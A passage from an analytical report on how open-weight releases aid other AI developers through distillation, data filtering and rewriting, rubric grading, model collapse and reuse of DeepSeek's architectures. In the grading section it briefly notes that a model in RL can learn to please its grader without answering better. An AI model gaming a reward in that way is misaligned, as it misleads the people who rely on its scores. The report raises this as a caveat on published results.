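Cutting RL compute tenfold reduces the total compute for a model by much less. In the Olmo 3 figures given earlier, RL took 8% of the final run's compute and 17% of the project's, so cutting it to a tenth would give a compute multiplier of about 1.08 for the final run or 1.18 for the project. The effect is larger for a developer that also starts from a released base. RL made up more than half of the final run's compute after pretraining, so the same cut would roughly halve the compute such a developer needs. These estimates would be too low if the teacher also let a small student match a larger model, since that would save pretraining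 compute too.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the method on Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter base model. It first trained the model to 60% on AIME using 400,000 prompts with answers written by QwQ-32B, an earlier open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 more prompts then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training only on the teacher's text would have taken about two million prompts. It estimates that this would have required 9 times as much compute if the text already existed, or 30 times as much if the developer had to generate it.

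This confirms that the method works outside Alibaba, but how much compute it saves is less certain. The company that ran the experiment extrapolated its result for two million prompts from smaller runs, and took its figure for RL from Alibaba's report. It also sells a service for this kind of training. The teacher it used in the end was Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the same base model, which scores 76.0% on AIME and which anyone could download. The experiment therefore produced a slightly worse copy of an existing model. It shows that learning from a teacher takes little compute, but a developer gains from it only if the student ends up with something the teacher lacks.

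Using a released model to teach a small one saves only a modest amount of money. *Confucius3-Math* used RL alone and reports a total cost of 13,109 GPU-hours, or about $26,000, which few AI companies would find a serious barrier. The savings could matter far more for large models, but fewer released models are capable enough to teach them.

### Merging several teachers

Since 2025, developers have also used on-policy distillation to combine several teachers. RL for mathematics can interfere with RL for programming or for following instructions, so some developers train a specialist in each subject and then merge them. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi does this. Xiaomi fine-tunes one model on a broad set of examples and trains copies of it with RL, one for each subject. The student, which starts as the fine-tuned model, attempts tasks from all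 the subjects, and the specialist in each subject scores its attempts.

In a test with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the merged student kept 94% of the specialists' gains over the starting model. RL on all three subjects together achieved 88%, and text distillation from the same specialists achieved 82%. In instruction-following and programming, the student matched its specialist teachers with 25,000 to 30,000 samples. Joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples in each subject to come close.

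The comparison of sample counts leaves out the specialists, which each needed about 150,000 to 175,000 samples. With those included, the method takes more training than joint RL. Xiaomi gets a better model and can develop the specialists in parallel, but it doesn't save compute. Even so, the method has spread. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts more than ten teachers for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

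In Xiaomi's method, the specialists that teach the merged model token by token are models Xiaomi trained itself. Released models contributed earlier in the 30-billion-parameter test, by providing text for SFT. Ma and colleagues built the instruction-following examples with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the programming examples with other open models. Most of the mathematics examples came from a public dataset made by a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1.

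### When an existing teacher beats ordinary pretraining

Distillation can also replace part of pretraining. Instead of learning only which token came next in a text, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every token that might have come next. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when this is worth doing. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

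*L*_S = *L*_T + *G* × (*A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β)^γ

*L*_S and *L*_T are the student's and the teacher's errors (cross-entropies) in predicting ordinary text. *N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are constants. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a very large student with unlimited data ends up with the teacher's error. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's error only through *L*_T.

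The factor *G* describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

*G* = *L*_T^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*_T ÷ (*d*₁ × *L*₀))^(1 ÷ *f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

*L*₀ is the error the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are again positive constants. As the teacher improves, *L*_T falls but *G* rises. The student benefits at first, but once the teacher is far enough ahead, *G* rises faster than *L*_T falls and the student gets worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. A small student therefore learns best from a fairly modest teacher.

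Whether distillation pays depends on who bears the cost of the teacher. The total compute is roughly:

compute = training the student + running the teacher on the student's data + training the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues find that a developer who wants a single student and would also have to train the teacher should instead use all its compute to train the student in the ordinary way. If the teacher already exists, training it takes no further compute, and distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up.

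Once a model is released, every other developer can use it as a teacher without having to train one, but they still have to run it. A model uses about a third as much compute to process a token as to train on it, so a teacher as large as the student adds about a third to the compute needed for training, and one three times as large doubles it. Mixture-of-experts teachers need less compute than their total size suggests, because only the active parameters count. By this estimate, R1, with 37 billion active parameters, would add just under 40% to the compute needed to train a 32-billion-parameter student.

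The threshold limits how much a release can help well-funded followers. Companies now train even small models on many trillions of tokens, far more than the 512 billion in the study, so some of them may be past the point where a teacher helps. Busbridge and colleagues list model families from Google, Nvidia and Apple in which distillation during pretraining gave better models, but also one report of the opposite. The formula predicts error on ordinary text, which is an imperfect guide to skill in mathematics or programming. The tokenizer problem also applies to probability matching during pretraining. The results support using a released teacher for small and medium-sized models on limited budgets, but give little reason to expect large savings at the frontier.

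### The strongest teacher is often not the best

The capacity gap appears in post-training too. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to find good training data for reasoning models, compared R1 with QwQ-32B as teachers. R1 was the stronger model, ahead by 8% on GPQA Diamond and by 23% on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. But student models taught by QwQ-32B did better on average, by 1.9% in programming and 2.6% in mathematics.

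*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of teachers and students and found no simple rule for matching them. Very large teachers often did worse than QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models often gave worse results than teachers closer to the student's own family. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that students' results improved as teachers got stronger, but then levelled off.

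On-policy distillation is even more sensitive to the match between teacher and student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and stronger model from the same company as the student. The student then scored 45.6% on AIME 2025, down from 51.5% with the specialist and about the same as before distillation. On AIME 2026 it scored 51.6%, down from 65.3% and below its starting point. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and both scores dropped below 1%. At the start of training, the larger model's probabilities were about five times further from the student's than the specialist's were, so training with it mostly penalised what the student wrote.

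This is a problem for anyone using a released model as a teacher, because an outside teacher's probabilities will usually differ more from the student's than those of a teacher the developer trained itself. The developer can narrow the gap by training the student on the teacher's text before on-policy training begins. Alibaba did this with its small Qwen3 models, which learned from much larger ones.

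These results also suggest that any one release adds less when developers can use a similar model instead. If QwQ-32B teaches as well as R1, a developer that can't get R1 loses little. The first capable open-weight reasoning model probably helped other developers far more than the next few did, including any that scored higher.

### What the students did not learn

Distilled models can do much better on headline tests than in general use. The table shows results from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* for Alibaba's older 32-billion-parameter model, a model of the same size distilled from R1, and Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba distilled from its own larger models.

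| Test | Qwen2.5 32B, Alibaba's version | Qwen 32B taught by R1 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 18.8 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.4 | 54.5 | 63.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.5 | 72.5 | 85.4 |
| Using tools (BFCL) | 62.8 | 53.5 | 70.4 |
| Instructions over several turns and languages (Multi-IF) | 63.2 | 31.3 | 74.8 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 74.5 | 60.8 | 91.7 |

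R1's student improved greatly in mathematics and programming but was worse than the older model at everything else in the table. It scored half as high as the older model on following instructions over several turns and languages. R1 itself handled open-ended requests well, scoring 92.3% on Arena-Hard in DeepSeek's own test, so the student didn't acquire a skill that its teacher had.

Distillation itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen3-14B was also distilled, and it beats R1's student on all six tests at less than half the size. It had a newer base model, and Alibaba gave it a wider range of training, while DeepSeek stopped after one round of SFT. A follower can therefore get a broad model from a released teacher, but it has to supply prompts for every skill it cares about and will probably need to do further training. Anyone who judges followers by AIME scores will overestimate how far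 they have caught up.

Very small students are more limited. Qwen3-0.6B, also distilled, scored 27.9% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give about 25%. Thinking Machines Lab also cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy, a failure that users may not notice at first.

### How a student can pass its teacher

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly ends up equal to it. To make the student better than the teacher, the developer has to add something, such as more training or a better choice of examples.

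The simplest addition is more training. After merging their specialists, Ma and colleagues used the merged student as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction-following, then distilled those into it as well. The new specialists were slightly better on average than the original ones, and the student recovered 99% of the original specialists' gains, up from 94% after the first round. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) presents a method that took a 0.6-billion-parameter student past its 8-billion-parameter teacher's score of 64.5% on a type of logic puzzle. Ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed partway through the same task and never reached the teacher's level. In competition mathematics, the new method took a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to over 41% in 150 updates, while RL alone reached 35% after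 240.

A weaker teacher can also help a stronger student, if the developer picks the right kind. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote out its reasoning produced much better students than one with 32 billion that didn't, although the small teacher scored only 27.5% on a set of competition problems and the large one 42.5%. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics, matched or beat the results of RL that took more compute. The student evidently learned from the examples how to use knowledge it already had. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar effect in pretraining. Students learned from weaker teachers, and a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters led to better results on downstream tests than one with 8 billion.

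In principle, then, a frontier developer could learn something from a released model weaker than its own. But the students in these experiments were small, and most had not been trained with RL, so they could learn a new way of reasoning even from a weak teacher. A frontier developer has already trained its models to reason at length, so it would need a released model that is better than its own at some particular task. Even then, training a specialist itself might be cheaper.

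## Making and filtering training data with released models

Developers also use released models to prepare training data. A model that sorts web pages or rewrites clumsy articles can be much smaller and weaker than the model the developer is training. Unlike a teacher model, which needs a skill that the student lacks, it mainly needs good reading comprehension, because the knowledge is already in the text.

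*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, whose author worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, says that most of what people call distillation is this kind of processing. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's paper on those models, reports that it used two versions of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to screen academic PDFs for personal information, and then discarded 4.9% of them.

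### Filtering trillions of tokens

Much of the web is advertising, lists of keywords and other text from which a model learns little. A large model can recognise good pages, but running it on every page would cost too much. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face solved this problem for a dataset called FineWeb-Edu.

Hugging Face started with 15 trillion tokens of English web text, from which it had already removed spam and many duplicates. It used Meta's open-weight Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those scores. The classifier used an existing small model to turn each page into a list of numbers that summarised its content, and a linear regression to predict Llama's score from those numbers.

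On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% at picking out the pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher. (F1 combines the share of good pages that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are good.) Hugging Face then ran the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 GPU-hours, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens.

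Without the classifier, running Llama-3-70B on all 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 1.5 million GPU-hours, more than the final pretraining run of the largest Olmo 3 model. Scoring only the sample with Llama-3-70B would take about 54 GPU-hours, assuming 1,200 tokens per page. Both estimates assume that the model needs about 140 billion operations to read a token, two for each parameter, and that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

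Penedo and colleagues tested the filter by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the model trained on the filtered text was worse at predicting ordinary web pages and forum posts.

Strict filtering also leaves less text. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). A developer that trains on tens of trillions of tokens can't throw away more than 90% of its data without repeating the rest many times, so strict filters are most useful for smaller training runs.

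Other developers benefited from Llama's labels without running Llama. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a later model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. The method is also still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses Hugging Face's scoring instructions for other languages, adding only the name of the language.

But developers could have filtered the web without Llama 3. Meta had already used this technique to prepare Llama 3's training data, so a developer with a good private model didn't need a released one. DCLM, another public dataset, was filtered with a simple classifier trained on existing examples of good answers, without having a large model score web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 21 billion tokens from each source. Training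 on DCLM gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 tests, compared with 11.82 for training on the FineWeb pages with educational scores of 4 or 5.

### Rewriting web text

Developers can also pretrain on a mixture of ordinary web text and pages that a model has rewritten, for example as encyclopedia articles, tables or mathematics problems.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text.

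*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a similar gain, though the paper comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 60% web text and 40% synthetic text matched a model trained on 180 billion tokens of web text after only 23 billion tokens, 7.7 times fewer.

Neither result is a compute multiplier for open-weight releases. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline. DatologyAI's baseline was lightly filtered text, but the pages it rewrote were better than that baseline. A developer without a rewriting model would at least have filtered its data. The token counts also leave out the compute spent on rewriting.

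A smaller test in *BeyondWeb* better isolates the effect of rewriting. DatologyAI trained one model on 10 billion tokens of good web text, repeated twice, and another on the same text once plus a rewritten version of it. The first model scored 45.5% on average and the second 49.2%.

Niklaus and colleagues tested several styles of rewriting by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. The table shows the average scores. DCLM, the best web-only dataset in the study, averaged 13.77.

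| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat DCLM, but rewriting mostly helped with factual knowledge and reading comprehension, and scores on some common-sense tests fell. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from training text that resembles the tests.

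Rewriting can also make data worse. The Allen Institute tested five kinds of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, and only the question-and-answer pairs did better than natural text. It left the others out of Olmo 3.

### A small model is often enough

Niklaus and colleagues also tested five sizes of Gemma 3 as the rewriting model. The rows show the rewriter's size, and the columns show the size of the model they trained.

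| Rewriter | 500M model | 1.2B model | 2.9B model | 6.2B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

A rewriter with 1 billion parameters produced good enough training data for a model six times its size, and larger rewriters added little or nothing. Other studies found that the rewriter needed to be larger. Kang and colleagues got better data from an 8-billion-parameter Llama than from a 3-billion-parameter one, but no further gain from a 70-billion-parameter one. DatologyAI found little improvement beyond 3 billion. None of these studies tested models close in size to today's frontier models.

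A model that follows instructions more closely doesn't always produce better training data. Qwen 3 1.7B followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems almost perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began in exactly the same way. SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model of the same size, often left solutions unfinished, but training on its more varied text produced better models.

The compute needed to rewrite training data depends heavily on the rewriter's size. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so writing a token with a rewriter of *R* parameters takes about *R* ÷ 3*N* as much compute as training a model of *N* parameters on that token. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter adds about 7% to the compute for each rewritten token. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter would add about 290%, which could use up all the compute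 saved. These are low estimates, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

### Writing problems and grading answers

Developers also use released models to write new exercises. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote part of the mathematics data for OLMo 2, which includes a 13-billion-parameter model. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute took 7,500 problems from the training set of a mathematics benchmark and generated 100 similar problems from each, then generated solutions as computer programs and explanations in plain English. A short training run on equal parts of this data and web text raised the model's score on the benchmark by 13.2 points. Some of these exercises also train the new model to reason, so they overlap with distillation.

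A weak model's poor answers can also be useful as training data. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the institute trained its model to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B over answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The developers believe the model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the quality of the better one.

In RL, a program can check a mathematical answer, but it can't easily judge an essay or medical advice. Developers therefore write a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should do, and have a model check each item. In a simple version, the reward is:

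reward = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *s* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and the weights *w* add up to 1. If three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that meets the first and third earns 0.7. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses this method to train Qwen3-4B, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the grader.

A single training run can use several released models. In *MatrixReward* (2026), which trains Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five criteria for each request and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B grades the answers. With 2,560 requests, eight attempts at each and three passes through the data, the grader has to assess about 61,000 answers.

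The grader does not have to be a frontier model. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with three graders and found that Qwen3-32B was competitive with Qwen3-235B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude tended to reward longer answers, so the model trained with it hit its length limit more often. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got better results from a 1.7-billion-parameter grader than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller grader used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, while the larger one wrote out its verdicts, so the result doesn't show that small graders are better in general.

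These experiments may overstate how much the models improved. During RL, a model can learn to score higher with a particular grader without giving better answers. *MatrixReward* uses the same Qwen model as the grader in training and in the final tests, and *From Structure to Validity* also uses its training grader for the final test on medical questions.

### What open weights add to this work

Developers can do all these jobs through a closed model's API, but open weights make them cheaper at scale. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce the 486-billion-token dataset FinePhrase in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At the roughly $2 per GPU-hour implied by the *Confucius3-Math* figures, that would cost about $29,000, or 6 cents per million tokens. An earlier project needed about 352,000 GPU-hours to write 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Developers can also run downloaded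 models on whatever hardware they have. The Allen Institute used a government supercomputer to make synthetic data for Olmo 3.

Downloaded weights also stay the same. A company can change or withdraw the model behind its API, which makes it hard to extend a dataset later or repeat an experiment. If the grader changed halfway through RL, it would start rewarding the model in training for something different. Probes also require the grader's internal activations, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

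A licence may also allow developers to train on the output. The Allen Institute found a useful set of mathematics pages rewritten by Llama, but Llama's licence restricted their use. The institute made its own version with Qwen3, and training on it raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. Its replacement for a Llama-written programming dataset produced a gain of 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 from the same number of tokens of the original.

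This suggests that developers can often replace one released model with another for this work, so a new open-weight model may speed up data processing very little, even if it is much more capable than earlier ones. A developer that can pretrain a large model could also train its own small rewriter, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM2. Released models help most when a developer has no suitable model of its own, or when a task, such as writing very hard problems, needs a strong one.

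### Does training on generated text make models worse?

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for what happens when each new model learns only from text generated by the previous one. Each model misses some rare facts and expressions, and the next model can't learn them from its output. If this also happened in ordinary training, open-weight releases could eventually slow progress by filling training data with generated text.

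A simple statistical example shows how the errors build up. Suppose someone estimates an average from *n* real measurements with variance *σ*², so the estimate has variance *σ*² ÷ *n*. They then generate *n* artificial measurements around that estimate, also with variance *σ*², and estimate the average again from those alone. The new sample adds its own random error, which doubles the variance of the estimate. If they keep repeating this, the *k*th estimate has variance *kσ*² ÷ *n*, which grows without limit.

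Now suppose they keep all the data. The sample added in round *k* makes up only 1/*k* of the total, so it adds only 1/*k*² as much variance:

variance after *k* rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) × *σ*² ÷ *n*

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays limited even though the real measurements become a tiny share of the data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it.

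*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data prevents collapse only if the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. That study compared mixtures of real and synthetic data with an equal amount of purely real data. In the example above, the final variance is 1.64 times what the real measurements alone would give. This is collapse if the term covers any loss of accuracy, but not if the error has to keep growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions that researchers have used.

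A developer that is running out of good text often can't get an equal amount of fresh real data, so it has to either repeat the text it has or add a rewritten version. In DatologyAI's test, adding the rewritten version gave better results.

Current practice is much closer to adding synthetic data to real data than to replacing real data with it. Olmo 3's main pretraining mixture had about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, papers, code and other existing text, with no source labelled synthetic. By the paper's labels, about 58% of the next 100 billion tokens were synthetic, or about 1% of the two stages combined. Other developers use far more synthetic text, but they usually mix it with real text. Even research on scarce data keeps the originals. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, trains on real documents alongside the rewritten ones. Old web snapshots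 also remain available, so new generated text doesn't erase what people wrote earlier. *Position* (2025) assumes this when it distinguishes accumulating data from replacing it.

The risk of collapse also depends on the type of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse after one round of training on rewritten pages. Training on textbooks that a model wrote from short outlines caused some of the expected damage, especially with small amounts of data. Rewriting is probably safer because each new text starts from a real page.

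Kang and colleagues did not test what happens over many rounds, and their largest model had 3 billion parameters. Newer web snapshots also contain unlabelled generated text, so developers may not know how much of their "real" data people wrote. Keeping older snapshots gives developers some protection, but those snapshots contain nothing about recent events.

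## Reusing published designs and running experiments on released models

Developers can also copy a released model's design without using its weights or outputs. Several have adopted designs from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and later used as the base for R1. They have also adopted GRPO, an RL method that DeepSeek published earlier in 2024.

### Three designs and the costs they cut

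DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, like the Kimi K2.5 model that Cursor used. Each of its layers has an attention step, in which a token draws information from earlier tokens, and a step that processes each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, experts do the second step. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight more from a pool of 256. Because each token uses so few experts, V3 takes little computation to train for a model with 671 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts its training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

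DeepSeek did not invent mixtures of experts, so other developers could have made much of this saving anyway. Its own contribution was to use many small experts and keep them evenly busy. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually penalised uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly relies on a different method. The router gives expert *i* a score *s*ᵢ for each token, and the program picks the eight experts with the highest values of

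*s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ

After each training step, the method lowers *b*ᵢ for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the score on MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A model keeps a record of every earlier token in every layer, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. V3 uses MLA to compress this record to 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, its 61 layers need 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or about 70 KB. Zhao and colleagues give 327 KB for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and 516 KB for the large Llama. The cache for a text of 128,000 tokens would therefore take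 up 9 GB in V3, 42 GB in Qwen and 66 GB in Llama. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), a study from outside DeepSeek, also calculates a roughly fivefold saving over the usual method, grouped-query attention. MLA mostly makes models cheaper to run, but it also helps with RL, where the model has to generate huge numbers of long attempts.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, makes RL itself need less memory. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and this model is often as large as the one in training. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the results:

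advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO needs two copies of the model in memory instead of three. The saving in compute is less clear, because GRPO usually needs more attempts per question, and generating them takes more compute. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives 64 or more attempts per question as typical for stable training.

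### The V3 layout in other developers' models

Moonshot, the Korean telecoms company SK Telecom and Z.ai have all trained large models with designs from DeepSeek:

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Layers | Experts to choose from | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 61 | 256 | MLA |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 384 | MLA |
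| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 80 | 256 | MLA and sparse attention |
| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 61 | 256 | MLA and sparse attention |

Moonshot's paper *Kimi K2* (2025) calls the model's architecture "similar to DeepSeek-V3" and says Moonshot arrived at it through its own scaling experiments. Moonshot used more experts than DeepSeek because a larger pool lowered the model's error for the same compute, according to the commentary *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). Moonshot also cut the number of attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, from 128 to 64. Kimi K2.5 has the same layout as K2, so Cursor's Composer 2, which was built from K2.5's weights, inherited much of DeepSeek's design.

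SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch. Its layers are as wide as V3's, and like V3 it has 256 experts and uses eight of them plus a shared one for each token. These matches don't prove that SK Telecom copied the numbers from V3. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that SK Telecom chose 256 experts to fit its compute budget and because powers of two suit the hardware. The report credits MLA to DeepSeek and cites Moonshot's experiments for the choice of 64 attention heads. SK Telecom could therefore draw on both DeepSeek's work and Moonshot's improvements to it.

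Both A.X K2 and GLM-5 also use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a later design in which a small component picks out the earlier tokens that matter most. In A.X K2 it picks 2,048, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. Z.ai's paper *GLM-5* (2026) reports this cuts the compute for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. Z.ai needed only 20 billion tokens to adapt its model to the design, compared with 943.7 billion for DeepSeek. The adapted model did better than the original on one long-text test (86.0 against 79.7) and worse on another (63.0 against 66.3). DeepSeek may have trained longer than it needed to, but Z.ai also knew from the start that the design could work.

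Copying MLA was harder. Z.ai used a different optimizer (the program that updates the weights) from DeepSeek's, and with it, MLA did worse than grouped-query attention, scoring 33.5% on HumanEval compared with 38.5%. Z.ai changed the optimizer and raised the MLA score to 36.7%. It also changed the size and number of the attention heads, because DeepSeek had chosen them to suit a particular Nvidia chip. Developers can learn what to try from a published design, but they still have to test it in their own training system. The need for this testing may partly explain why final runs took only about an eighth of Z.ai's research compute spending in the estimate given earlier.

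Other developers have adopted these designs too. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 770-billion-parameter model under a Tencent licence that uses MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention. But Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab trained partly on text generated by other released models, uses grouped-query attention instead. Moonshot has since moved away from V3's layout. The model card for *Kimi K3* describes a new form of attention and a pool of 896 experts, and Moonshot claims that these changes make scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2.

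### What the weights add to the technical report

Developers could have copied most of this from DeepSeek's papers alone. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the formulas, the size of each part and the main training settings. Even a few settings can be useful. When a university in Abu Dhabi trained its 70-billion-parameter model *K2-V2* (2025), which is unrelated to Kimi K2, it chose the learning rate by looking at Llama 3 70B and checking against its own small experiments. (The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights.)

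Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can check that the design works by testing V3 on new questions, whereas readers of a report on a private model have to trust the developer's scores. But outsiders cannot confirm how much V3 cost to train by running it. DeepSeek says the final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per hour. That excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, the costs that a published design helps others avoid. DeepSeek has not said how large those costs were.

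Developers also compare their own models with released ones. DeepSeek used its own testing system to compare V3's base model with the base models of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B. Companies rarely offer base models through an API, so this comparison probably depended on the released weights. Z.ai tested a feature that lets a model draft several tokens at once and then check them. On Z.ai's private prompts, GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time and DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 2.55. Z.ai is unlikely to have found the DeepSeek figure in a technical report, because it depends on the prompts.

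Finished weights also let developers test new designs with less training. Z.ai took GLM-9B, a small model it had already released, and replaced half of its attention layers with kinds that need less computation. It trained each version on 190 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tokens it later used to train GLM-5's base model. On a long-text test with 128,000-token inputs, the simplest version lost 30 points and even the best lost nearly 6. Z.ai then tried DeepSeek's sparse attention on another small model and lost only 0.35 points. Z.ai could have experimented on its own models without releasing them, but other developers can now run similar tests on the same weights.

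### A shared test bed for reinforcement learning

Researchers who study RL rely heavily on released models. RL changes the weights, so ordinary API access is not enough, and few university groups can afford to pretrain a capable model. RL on a small released model is much cheaper. Confucius3-Math, for example, cost $26,000 in total. Groups that start from the same model can also compare their methods directly.

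GRPO is an example of a training method that moved from a small model to a large one. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced it with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. By December, DeepSeek had used it to train V3, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters. But DeepSeek trained both models, so it could have done this without releasing either. Publishing the method and the models let others use and test GRPO.

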